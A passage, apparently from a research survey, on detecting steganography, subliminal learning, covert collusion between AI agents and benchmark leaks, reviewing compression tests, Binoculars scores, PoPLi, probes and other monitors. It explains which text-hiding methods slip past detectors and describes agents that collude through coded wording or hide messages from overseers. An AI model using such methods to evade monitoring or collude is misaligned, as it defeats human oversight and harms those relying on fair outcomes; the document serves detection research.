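The assumptions contradict each other unless the payload is trivial. By definition, S yields M2, and Extract then yields P, so the meaning alone determines the payload. The first step also assumes that S can be recovered from a message whenever the message can be recovered from S. If that holds for M2, it holds for M1 too. A program of constant length can then go from M1 to S, from S to M2 and from M2 to P, so K(P|M1) = O(1). But the fifth step requires K(P|M1) to be nearly as large as K(P). Both can be true only if K(P) is at most a constant, which leaves practically nothing to hide. By the same reasoning, M1 and M2 determine each other, so their complexities differ by at most a constant and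 the predicted increase can't occur.

The claim in the first step is also false in general. If S is M2 followed by the results of a million coin tosses, anyone can read M2 from S, but nobody can reconstruct the results from M2. The theorem still fails without the claim, because S could be any two texts joined together, and the definition would then give those texts the same meaning.

A text's wording contains information that its meaning does not. "Sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing, so a description of the meaning doesn't determine which one the writer used. A sender can hide one bit in that choice. This is a problem for Shportko's definition, which allows only a constant amount of such freedom, however long the text is.

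A weaker statement survives. Extract recovers P from M2, so K(M2) ≥ K(P) − O(1), which means that a text must be at least about as complex as the payload inside it. If the meaning is also recoverable from M2, in some form S that is independent of the payload, then

K(M2) ≥ K(S) + K(P) − O(log n)

This limits how much a sender can fit into a text, but it doesn't make M2 more complex than M1. An innocent text also contains its meaning plus many arbitrary choices of wording. If a report has 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit, those choices can add as much as 20 bits, whether an innocent writer makes them by habit or chance or a sender makes them to encode the payload.

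Shportko's original inequality holds if the receiver can recover the exact cover as well as the payload, since M2 then determines M1 without S. Such reversible methods exist, but simple synonym replacement isn't one of them, because once "fine" has replaced "decent", the receiver can't tell from the text which word was there before.

### The Binoculars experiment

Since nobody can compute K, Shportko tests the prediction with *Binoculars*, a score that Hans and colleagues published in 2024 for detecting machine-written text. The score is a ratio computed with two related language models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. The numerator is the average code length per token of the text under the first model, which is the logarithm of the text's *perplexity*. The denominator is the average code length that tokens predicted by one model would have under the other. The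 denominator is large where many continuations are reasonable, so dividing by it corrects for passages that are hard to predict anyway. A high score means the actual words are less predictable than the context suggests.

Shportko connects this score with the theorem by assuming that a model's code length per token is within some small error of K(x) per token for every text x. No computable score can meet this condition, because a program could search for the first text of a given length with a high score. That program would be a short description of the text, so K(x) would be low even though the score is high. The assumption may still be roughly right for ordinary prose.

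In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 hid three bits in each sentence by making it suggest one of eight colours. To encode red, for example, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". Shportko built 300 texts of one to six sentences from excerpts of the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. A model that read the altered texts named the right colour for 95.7% of sentences. After another model paraphrased the texts, this fell to 54.8%, still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

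The encoded texts had a mean Binoculars score of 1.649, and their paraphrases had a mean of 1.338. If paraphrasing had no average effect on the score, a difference at least this large would have a probability of less than one in a million (paired t-test, t = 5.11). The paraphrase scored lower in 63.3% of pairs.

The effect is small despite the impressive probability. Dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs gives the average difference in units of its standard deviation:

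5.11 / √300 ≈ 0.30

With 300 pairs, even a difference this small is easy to distinguish from zero. But a monitor has only one version of each text, so it can't compare the two scores. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the reported means and standard deviations, a random encoded text would score higher than a random paraphrase about 59% of the time, an AUROC of 0.59. This estimate is rough because the scores are heavily skewed and one encoded text scored 14.6.

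The experiment also compares the wrong texts. The theorem concerns the difference between a text with a payload and its cover, but Shportko reports no scores for the original sentences. A paraphrasing model tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, which could lower the score even if the text had never contained a payload. The paraphrases also still contain part of the payload, since more than half of their colours were readable. A better control would be to have the same model rewrite the same sentences with no colour to convey.

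Cruder hiding methods are easier to detect. Shportko cites an earlier test in which acrostics, whose initial letters spell out a message, raised Binoculars scores by 2.23 standard deviations.

### Five bytes per kilobyte

Allowing for decoding errors, Shportko estimates that the colour code carries about 39 bits (5 bytes) per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing reduces the estimate to about 14 bits, less than 2 bytes.

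An ordinary compressor would be unlikely to reveal a 5-byte payload in a single text. In Tacconelli's tests, gzip compressed each kilobyte of *Alice* to about 365 bytes and each kilobyte of the government report to about 280. The difference between these two texts, neither of which contains hidden data, is 85 bytes per kilobyte, or 17 times the payload. Even Nacrith, which uses a language model, produced results for three samples of modern prose that ranged from 81 to 98 bytes per kilobyte, a spread of more than three times the payload.

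The compressed size could change by more than 5 bytes, because the colour code is inefficient. Adding "bloodshed and" to a sentence takes 14 characters to convey three bits, and gzip probably needs several bytes to store those characters. But a monitor without the original sentence can't distinguish extra bytes that encode a message from those that come from the writer's usual style. It would have to average over many texts and compare them with rewrites by the same model without a hidden message.

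### Trained detectors

Most researchers who try to detect hidden messages in text train classifiers on examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 detection methods and lists only five that can use large language models. One of them uses the length, perplexity and log-probability of texts, so it relies on much the same information as a compression test.

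The usual test data may make these detectors look better than they are. Most studies use film reviews, tweets or news articles from old collections as the innocent texts. They give the opening words of those texts to a language model, which writes a continuation that contains a payload. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising machine-written text, without detecting the payload. Dimgba and Williams (2026) argue similarly in *STEGOGUARD-LM* that when Binoculars and related scores separate human from machine text, this doesn't show that they can separate encoded from ordinary outputs of the same model. A monitor of AI agents has to make the second distinction.

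Dimgba and Williams avoid this flaw by comparing ordinary answers from two 7-billion-parameter models with versions of the same answers that contain payloads. They test three ways of hiding bits:

- *Token-rank encoding* splits the model's eight likeliest next tokens into two groups, and each payload bit decides which group the next token comes from. It hides one bit per token.
- *Synonym encoding* swaps words from a shared list and hides only one to four bits per answer.
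- *Unicode encoding* inserts invisible characters, which a simple scan always finds.

For the first two, Dimgba and Williams's detector combines 17 measurements. Ten of these describe the probabilities that two other language models assign to the text. They include the average log-probability and how much it varies between sentences. For the results in the table, Dimgba and Williams tested it on topics absent from its training data.

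| Hiding method | AUROC | Detected at a false positive rate of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Token rank | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |

Token-rank encoding is easy to detect because it often forces the model to use an unlikely token. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and the next 5%, the payload will rule out the first about half of the time. The second token takes 4.3 bits to encode instead of 0.15, and this can happen at many points in an answer. The synonym code is harder to detect because it changes only a few words. Training a separate detector for synonyms alone barely helped, raising the AUROC to 0.738 on a slightly larger set of texts.

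Even for token-rank encoding, which had an AUROC of 0.986, the detector caught only 49% of messages at the strict threshold. The false-alarm rate of about 1% at that threshold is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm among 104 ordinary answers, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. A looser threshold let the system disrupt all the token-rank messages and 72 of the 104 synonym messages, but it also flagged 35 of the 104 ordinary answers. The synonym code has the payload closest to what Ghanem's bidders would need, and the detector almost always missed it at the strict threshold.

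The detector performed almost as well with only the probability measurements (AUROC 0.891 across the three hiding methods) as with all 17 measurements without the scan for invisible characters (0.897). This supports using code lengths as a signal, although the detector had labelled examples of each hiding method, which may not be available in practice.

### When larger payloads are harder to detect

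In *FADRW*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on social media conversations in which fewer than 1% of the messages contained a payload. The detector examines each post along with the messages it replies to. Two of the hiding methods they tested show how much the sender's technique matters.

The first method runs arithmetic coding in reverse. The sender treats the payload as a compressed file and decompresses it with a language model, which produces fluent text. The receiver compresses the text with the same model to recover the payload. The second method, *adaptive dynamic grouping*, sorts the possible next tokens into groups with nearly equal total probability. The sender uses the payload to select a group, and the model then picks a token from it in the usual way.

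The table gives *F1 scores*, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Platform | Arithmetic coding, 0.24 bits per word | 3.27 bits per word | 4.88 bits per word | Dynamic grouping, 4.13 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 90% | 74% | 44% | 12% |
| X | 74% | 64% | 47% | 16% |
| Weibo | 77% | 35% | 19% | 23% |

With arithmetic coding, the detector did worse as the payload grew. This is probably because the sender restricts the model to a few very likely tokens at low rates, which makes the text unusually predictable. At higher rates, the model can use more of its normal vocabulary. A small payload may therefore make text compress unusually well, while the payload in Dimgba and Williams's token-rank method makes it compress badly. A monitor would need both an upper and a lower cutoff, as with packet delays.

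Dynamic grouping was hard to detect even when it hid about four bits per word, because it leaves token probabilities almost unchanged. Some newer methods preserve them exactly. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) finds that trained classifiers are right about 50% of the time on text from one such method, which is no better than guessing.

Access to a model's internals may help detect hidden information when its outputs look normal. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) studies models that developers or attackers have fine-tuned to hide secrets in their answers. It proves that such a model can hide large payloads while its perplexity stays within the range typical of fine-tuned models. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations were up to 33% more accurate at detecting secrets in these models than in the original ones. A company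 could run such a test on its own agents, but not on other companies' agents.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, a form of hidden information flow that can occur without any intent to hide information. They gave a *teacher* model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce data unrelated to the trait. When they trained a *student* model on the data, the student often acquired the trait.

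*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the teacher is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on such lists may name the cat as its favourite animal and even start answers with "Purrfect!". Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

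Data other than numbers can also carry a trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists chemical elements and randomly selected tokens as examples. Numbers gave the strongest effect in the original experiments, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). That paper trains its own students on 10,000 examples.

Before training the student, researchers discard any example with a visible link to the trait. *Mechanist* (2026) explains that the standard procedure also removes badly formatted examples and starts the student from the same base model as the teacher. When Cloud and colleagues instead used students from a different model family, the trait generally didn't pass on, so only certain recipients can use the information in the numbers. Anwar and colleagues use this kind of asymmetry to measure steganography.

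Cloud and colleagues failed to find the trait in the data by reading it, by asking language models to classify it, or by showing a model many examples at once to see whether it could pick up the trait. All three methods look for something a reader could recognise, and the numbers may contain nothing of that kind. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students copy their teachers at the level of individual activations rather than at the level of meaning. It therefore also examines the activations and gradients that the data produce in the original model, to see what one can recover before training starts.

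Other researchers have had some success locating the signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises work that traces it to a small number of *divergence tokens*, the points where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. One follow-up study identified the affected subsets of otherwise harmless datasets. Another averaged a model's internal representations over a whole dataset, which can reveal a consistent shift too small to see in any single example. The trait may disappear if the student's instructions differ between training and testing.

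gzip would almost certainly miss the signal. It can measure how often digits and short sequences repeat, but the trait changes the probabilities of particular numbers in particular contexts, and only the teacher's own base model gives those probabilities accurately. The payload is also tiny if one thinks of it as the name of the animal. Picking one of 16 animals takes four bits, spread over thousands of lists.

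A language model could in principle be a much better compressor. An auditor would calculate the code length of the whole dataset twice, once with the plain base model and once with the same model given an instruction such as "You love owls". If the second code is shorter, the data look more like the work of an owl-loving teacher. This is a reference test with the suspected trait in place of the known secret.

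The test would also have the guarantee against false alarms that is unavailable for ordinary prose. If the innocent numbers come straight from the base model, the auditor knows their exact probability distribution, so the chance that the second code saves t bits or more on them is at most 2^−t. If the instruction shortens the code by an average of only 0.001 bits per token, it would save 300 bits over a dataset of 300,000 tokens. That is far more than chance could explain, although no single list would look suspicious. Trying 1,000 possible traits would raise the threshold by only about 10 bits.

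This test is a proposal without data, and the saving of 0.001 bits is an invented figure. The auditor would need the base model, the original prompts and the sampling settings, and would have to account for the filter that removed some examples. The list of candidate traits would also have to include one close to the actual trait. Several existing defences have the same limitation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* notes that masking the divergence tokens, or adding the teacher's instruction to the training examples, works only for someone who already knows which trait to look for.

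## Detecting collusion between AI agents

An auditor looking for subliminal learning can test a dataset against a list of suspected traits. When two agents may be colluding, the auditor usually has no such list and has only the agents' outputs, which a pair test can compare with each other.

### Setting up a pair test

Suppose two sellers in an auction are suspected of colluding. For each seller, the monitor joins everything the seller wrote during one auction, in order, into a single file. It leaves out text the seller only received. In the simulated market that Denamganaï used, each seller's prompt included the other sellers' earlier messages, so the raw logs of any two sellers overlap heavily whether or not they collude. Prices, times and tool calls go into separate files, because the monitor has to round and align them before a compressor can find patterns.

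The files should end before the agents learn the outcome. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push the worse of two options. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion, but it detected nothing before the vote. A compression test could score well for the same reason if both colluders' files ended with a statement in favour of the same option.

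One auction is unlikely to be enough to detect collusion. Ghanem expects colluders to need only one to three bits per round. Suppose, using invented figures, that collusion adds two bits per round to the saving, and that the saving varies between innocent pairs with a standard deviation of 40 bits per round. Over n independent rounds, the excess grows to 2n bits and the standard deviation to 40√n. A test with a 1% false positive rate would then need about 2,200 rounds to catch half of the colluding pairs. At ten rounds per auction, that is 220 auctions, and the sellers would have to use the same kind of code throughout.

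If there is no reason to suspect a particular pair of agents, the monitor has to test every pair. A group of 16 agents contains 120 pairs, so a 1% false positive rate per pair would produce about one false alarm per innocent group on average.

The control pairs should match the suspected pairs in everything except collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained a simple classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, without using the text of the messages. It separated colluders from ordinary committee members with an AUROC of 0.883. When the comparison group consisted of agents that had received the same secret instructions and refused to follow them, the AUROC fell to 0.542. Compressed size depends strongly on length, so a pair test could also appear to detect collusion when it is only detecting a difference in message length.

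### Correcting for shared context

Agents with the same base model, prompt or task produce similar text without exchanging anything. All the traders in Denamganaï's market ran on the same model, and the sellers often discussed price floors openly even when nobody was colluding.

The theoretical remedy is to measure only what x and y share beyond a common context z, such as the auction rules and price history:

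I(x:y|z) = K(x|z) + K(y|z) − K(x,y|z)

Describing z and x together takes about as many bits as describing z first and then describing x with the help of z. Up to a small logarithmic error, K(x|z) is therefore K(x,z) − K(z). The same substitution in the other two terms gives

I(x:y|z) = K(x,z) + K(y,z) − K(x,y,z) − K(z)

For a real compressor, the monitor puts the context at the start of each file and calculates

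C(zx) + C(zy) − C(zxy) − C(z)

The formula measures how much space x saves in compressing y, beyond what z already saves. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) questions the use of such differences in compressed size, because a compressor may not process the first part of a joined file before the second. PPM and LZMA work from left to right, so they suit the formula better than bzip2. A language model that receives z as its prompt also suits it better than bzip2.

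The context z should contain everything both agents had before either of them wrote anything, and nothing else. If it leaves out part of what both agents read, the correction is too small. If it includes the agents' own messages, the correction removes the evidence of collusion, because x adds nothing to a context that already contains x. Some tasks also create a link between the agents' outputs that appears only once z is known. For example, if the instructions tell two purchasing agents to order exactly 1,000 units between them, one agent's order determines the other's, even though neither has sent a hidden message.

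The model's habits of style are harder to put into z, because nobody can list them all. The monitor can control for them by pairing one seller's messages with the other's from an unrelated auction. For these mismatched pairs, z has to contain the context of both auctions. The monitor can add an unrelated auction's context to z for the true pairs too, so that all the files are similar in length and composition. As another control, the monitor can pair each suspect with an honest third seller from the same auction, because those two share the facts of that day.

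The following example uses invented numbers. As in the earlier example of a pair test, the two bidders' messages compress to 1,600 and 1,650 bytes separately and to 3,050 together, a saving of 200 bytes. Adding the context gives these sizes:

| File | Compressed size |
|---|---|
| Context z | 4,000 bytes |
| z and the first bidder's messages | 5,150 bytes |
| z and the second bidder's messages | 5,190 bytes |
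| z and both bidders' messages | 6,310 bytes |

The corrected saving is

5,150 + 5,190 − 6,310 − 4,000 = 30 bytes

so 170 of the 200 bytes came from the shared context. Suppose that mismatched pairs save 22 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is then about 36 bytes, and the monitor raises no alarm. About 9% of innocent pairs would score at least as high as this one.

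The correction helps mainly by making scores vary less between innocent pairs. Without it, the standard deviation is 15 bytes, and the test catches about 16% of pairs with a secret agreement of 20 bytes. With it, the standard deviation falls to 6 bytes, and the test catches about 84%. But colluders who need only three bits per round for ten rounds share less than 4 bytes, and the test misses more than 95% of them.

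The corrected score also can't distinguish hidden messages from open conversation. If one seller remarks that demand is weak and the other replies to that remark, their texts share words even if neither contains a hidden message. The test is therefore better suited to agents that should have no contact, such as bidders in a sealed auction, because any reliable excess over the controls is then suspicious.

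### When the evidence is in the receiver's actions

A hidden instruction may show up only in the receiver's actions, in which case a pair test on messages misses it. In Denamganaï's covert code, seller A begins a remark with S to tell seller B to hold its price, or with L to tell B to lower it.

To detect this code, the monitor could write A's first letters as one sequence and B's price changes as another, then test whether the two are independent. In a calibration run, B followed the letter in 35 of 36 hours. If S and L are equally common and B's mistakes are equally likely in both directions, each letter provides about 0.8 bits of information about B's next move, or about 7 bits over the nine usable hours of one market.

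However, the monitor would first have to include initial letters among the features it tests. If it tested 1,000 features of the messages, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would rise by about 10 bits, from 6.6 to 16.6. Ten markets with this code would still provide about 74 bits of evidence, which is more than enough. In a harder version, A also stated an intention in plain words, which sometimes contradicted the letter. B then followed the letter in only 59 of 90 hours. The same calculation gives about 6 bits over all ten markets, too few to pass either threshold.

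A link between messages and actions does not prove collusion either, since a seller may lower its price because a competitor has truthfully said that demand is falling. Denamganaï's own test, *partner-outsider positive listening* (PoPLi), addresses this by changing the wording of a message while keeping its meaning. An honest listener should react the same way to both versions, but a partner that follows a code in the wording should react differently.

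The test replays B's logged prompt to B's model several times, with either A's original message or a paraphrase. It sorts the replies into four actions: lower the price, hold it, raise it or withdraw the offer. It then measures the *total variation distance* between the two versions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each action occurs. If B holds its price 90% of the time after the original and 30% after the paraphrase, and otherwise lowers it, the distance is 0.6. Random variation produces some distance even between two sets of replies to the same message, so the test subtracts an estimate of this random distance.

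The test then replaces B with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without B's private instructions and notes. The PoPLi score is B's distance minus the outsider's.

| Market | PoPLi | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
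| Covert code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Covert code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Covert code, stated intention contradicts | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The score clearly separates the markets with a code from those without one. But each estimate uses 40 replayed hours from ten markets, and an auditor with only one market would have at most nine hours to replay. Denamganaï also wrote A's remarks in advance and told B what the letters meant, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent such a code themselves.

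PoPLi doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the auditor needs the logged prompts and must be able to run the model. PoPLi misses codes based on meaning. If A mentions shipping costs to tell B to hold its price, a good paraphrase will still mention shipping costs. A convention that both agents learned in training would also be hard to detect, because the outsider runs on the same model and may have learned the convention too.

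### Measuring what a message is useful for

Anwar and colleagues also compare two readers, but they measure how much a message helps each with a task chosen by the auditor. The *receiver* knows the suspected code, while the *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's improvement from seeing the message minus the sentinel's. Dividing this gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised score, which is 0 if both benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits.

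This measure is closely related to compression. If each reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers and the auditor scores these predictions by code length, the improvement is the number of bits that the message saves when the reader encodes the correct answer. Unlike algorithmic mutual information, this measure counts only information that a particular reader can use. An encrypted message may completely determine the answer but saves no bits for a reader without the key. In practice, Anwar and colleagues mostly use accuracy instead of code length, because comparing probabilities between models is unreliable and sensitive to differences in style.

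In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips, using code words in its notes. "Sun" and "East" meant heads, and "Moon" and "West" meant tails. The notes raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned none of the code words gained only about 4 points, for a normalised gap of 0.92. A second sentinel, which had learned "Sun" and "Moon", gained 37 points, reducing the gap to 0.29.

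A poorly matched sentinel can give misleading results. When the sentinel was a much smaller model, the gap was sometimes negative, because readable notes helped the weaker model more. A sentinel that is good at breaking codes can also close the gap. Giving the sentinel more time to reason about the coin notes helped it work out the code words.

The auditor also has to choose the right task. In another test, Anwar and colleagues used a letter-substitution cipher that left numerals unchanged. The gap was large when the task was to find remarks about being tested, but near zero when it was to answer a maths question, because the sentinel could still read the numbers. For the bidders, a suitable task might be to predict the partner's next price. An auditor who tested only predictions of the winner could miss a code about delivery dates.

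The method requires a message that the auditor can replay, responses that the auditor can evaluate safely, and an effect that appears during the test. The auditor must be able to run the receiver but doesn't need access to model internals. A company could run its own agents this way but usually not a competitor's. The published experiments tested models reading their own notes or reasoning, not two agents colluding.

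### Tests on actions and outcomes

Some detectors don't need replay. According to Denamganaï, an earlier test for games by Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) uses mutual information between the players' joint actions. If two players each choose between two moves equally often, their actions share one bit per round when they always make the same choice and no information when they choose independently. The auditor needs only a record of the moves, not the players' messages or model internals. For sellers in a market, this test has the same confound as a pair test on text, because two sellers that both cut prices when demand falls will have related actions. The monitor would have to correct for demand, using the price history as z.

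*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures which agents benefit. The agents carry out cooperative tasks, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, in which the auditor can calculate every agent's reward. An agent's *regret* is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. For example, an agent that took a job worth 6 points when it could have had one worth 10 has a regret of 4. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. It is positive when the suspected colluders come closer to their best options, on average, than the other agents do.

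In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and compared these runs with runs without the channel. The coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models tested, but the collusion score, which a language model assigned after reading the messages, rose by at least one point out of five for only two. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show some increase in advantage by chance, so 11 out of 19 is weak evidence by itself. When they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models.

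The two measures often gave different results. Across models, the correlation between coalition advantage and the message score was slightly negative, at −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then chose ordinary actions. A test based only on messages would flag these agents even if their plans had no effect, and could miss agents that gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

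*Colosseum* doesn't need access to model internals, but the auditor must know all the rewards and which agents to suspect. Ghanem adds that the method is weaker when a hidden channel carries so few bits that the outcome barely changes.

*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) also works without model internals. Ghanem describes it as a mutual-information detector that uses only the agents' visible behaviour. Its tests cover a fixed family of codes in settings where the agents have no tools. Mohsin and Rahman add that it combines text-based tests over repeated runs of the same groups of agents.

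Ghanem's proposed detector, meant for agents from different companies, doesn't need model internals either. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- the mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as who wins the round, estimated by a neural network over many runs;
- a permutation test, which shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real assignment gives an unusual score;
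- differences between the agents' wording and ordinary text from the same setting;
- the timing of messages and actions, including how regular the intervals are;
- the order and variety of tool calls and their inputs.

A trained classifier combines these measurements into one score, and control runs without collusion set the alarm threshold. Combining them makes sense because colluders who hide a code well in their wording may still reveal it through timing or outcomes. However, the permutation test assumes that innocent agents are interchangeable. If one supplier wins more often because its costs are lower, shuffling identities will break that pattern too, and the test may flag an honest advantage as collusion.

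Ghanem's published results are placeholders, not measurements, so there is no evidence yet on how well the combination works.

### Looking inside the agents

A company that runs all the agents can also examine their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that give each agent a suspicion score based on its activations. They then used the scores and activations to assess each group of agents. One method takes the highest score in the group. Another, for groups of four with two suspected colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, much like a pair test.

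Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, includes a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and tells a partner the count through casual table talk, using a new code the pair invents for each game. The partner uses the count to decide how much to bet. Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions and applied them to blackjack without further training. For each of four models, the best of the scoring methods had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given only the transcripts and a few examples from the committee discussions, caught 11 of the 20 games with collusion.

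Mohsin and Rahman found that a probe could score well on NARCBench by detecting only the instruction to collude, because every colluder had received it and no honest agent had. They therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused. A probe trained the same way as Rose and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.46 for telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS, a published detector that looks for unusual activations, did little better, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

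They also compared probes with monitors that read only the public messages. The table shows results for 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 runs without it, measured before the committee voted.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Detected at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NARCBench probe | Activations | 7% | 0.76 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% | 0.68 |
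| Best language-model judge | Public messages | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with refusers as innocent cases | Activations | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | Activations | 45% | 0.91 |

The probe with an 86% detection rate still relied mostly on the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The last probe in the table was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and could decide whether to collude. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.73 in the same test, so it seems to detect something about the decision itself.

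Probes can also detect some collusion when agents are not instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned models on the replies of colluding agents, so no prompt had to mention collusion. The probe that had relied on instructions separated these agents from honest fine-tuned agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But with the alarm threshold from the earlier experiment, it also flagged 21% of the honest agents' runs.

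*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies a pair test more directly to activations. It finds that colluding agents share internal concepts that no other agent in the group has. This comparison resembles the control that pairs each suspect with an honest third seller. The test requires all agents to run on the same model, so that their activations are comparable. It also assumes that honest agents have the same role, because two honest agents that share a special task could otherwise look like colluders.

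A limited literature search found no study that used a compressor to detect collusion between AI agents. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) covers the two general approaches such a study could take: measuring the similarity of two files, as the NCD does, or checking which of several models compresses a file best. It also reports that different formulas for compression distance give very similar results in experiments, so a new formula is unlikely to help much.

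Mohsin and Rahman's word-frequency classifier is probably the closest available comparison. Like gzip, it uses surface patterns in the text, but it was trained on labelled examples of collusion and still caught only 20% of attempts. A compressor without such examples would probably do worse on the same committees. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote, so the messages may have contained little evidence for any text-based method to find.

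### Collusion without a hidden message

Agents can also collude through statements that are open and true. A seller might announce that it will keep its price at 95, and a competitor might decide to do the same. Ghanem points out that detectors designed to find hidden messages miss this kind of collusion because the agents communicate openly.

PoPLi correctly gives a score near zero here, because the partner and the outsider can both understand the announcement. The steganographic gap also disappears when anyone can read the signal. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The untrained base model could use the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap, even though the summaries led to biased decisions.

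Simple text analysis can work better than a probe when agents collude openly. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to published conversations in which agents had begun to do so without being told to. The probe had an AUROC of 0.50, while a classifier that counted words reached 0.89.

Agents may not need to communicate to collude. In one of Denamganaï's markets, two sellers shared a bonus and exchanged only neutral remarks, and neither PoPLi nor a monitor that read the first seller's messages detected anything. An auditor would have to look at the prices and who profits from them.

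## Detecting leaks of held-out data in model outputs

Colluding sellers may need to share only a few bits, but a leaked test file is much larger. *Held-out data* is material that developers keep away from a model, such as the questions and answers of a *benchmark*, a standard test of ability. When a model does suspiciously well on a benchmark, an auditor may want to find out:

- whether an output contains the held-out data;
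- whether the data was in the model's training set;
- whether an agent got hold of the answers while taking the test.

A model can have seen held-out data without its output showing this. For example, a model may have trained on a benchmark and never print a line of it, or an agent may find an answer on a web page and submit only the letter C. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) distinguishes between comparing an output with the training data and inferring, without that data, that the output contains memorised text. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separates contamination before a test from contamination during it.

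### Comparing an output with the held-out file

A reference test can show whether an output contains the data. If h is the held-out data and y the output, the saving is

C(y) + C(h) − C(yh)

To account for similarity that isn't caused by a leak, the auditor repeats the calculation with *decoys*, datasets of the same kind and size that the model never had access to. For example, a benchmark's creators could write 100 sets of questions, pick one at random as the test, and keep the other 99 secret as decoys. If nothing has leaked, the test set is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of having the largest saving. This is true for any compressor, even if the scores don't follow a bell curve.

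The following numbers are invented. A file of 200 multiple-choice questions with worked solutions compresses to 20,000 bytes with LZMA. When the auditor pairs an agent's report with the decoys, the average saving is 300 bytes, with a standard deviation of 25. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate is then about 358 bytes.

| Held-out data in the report | C(y) | C(yh) | Saving | Standard deviations above the decoys |
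|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 22,100 | 300 | 0 |
| One solution, word for word | 2,500 | 21,800 | 700 | 16 |
| The same solution, paraphrased | 2,500 | 22,180 | 320 | 0.8 |
| The answer letter for one question | 2,400 | 22,100 | 300 | 0 |

The test easily catches the copied solution because LZMA replaces over a thousand characters with a few pointers. The paraphrase keeps only some names, figures and technical terms, and about 21% of innocent reports would score at least as high.

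Each answer is one of four letters, so it carries two bits. The complete answer key is only 400 bits, or 50 bytes, which would raise the saving to 350 bytes, still below the threshold. LZMA would save those 50 bytes only if the held-out file listed the letters in a row, as the report does. If each letter follows its own question in the file, LZMA has no long match to use.

One leaked solution is a small part of a large file, so the auditor could also compare the report with each of the 200 solutions separately and keep the largest saving. The auditor must do the same for every decoy, since the largest of 200 savings is often high by chance.

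The choice of compressor may matter less for ranking than for measuring bits. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ranked 120 pairs of models by the average compression distance between their answers. The order was broadly the same with PPMd, LZMA and gzip. But each distance was averaged over several prompts, and a ranking based on single outputs would be less stable.

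### Catching a paraphrase with a language model

A language model can use a source to compress a document further even when the wording has changed. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure how much a suspicious document's code length falls when the language model is first given a possible source. They tested this on 6,791 pairs of scientific documents in which language models had rewritten the source material.

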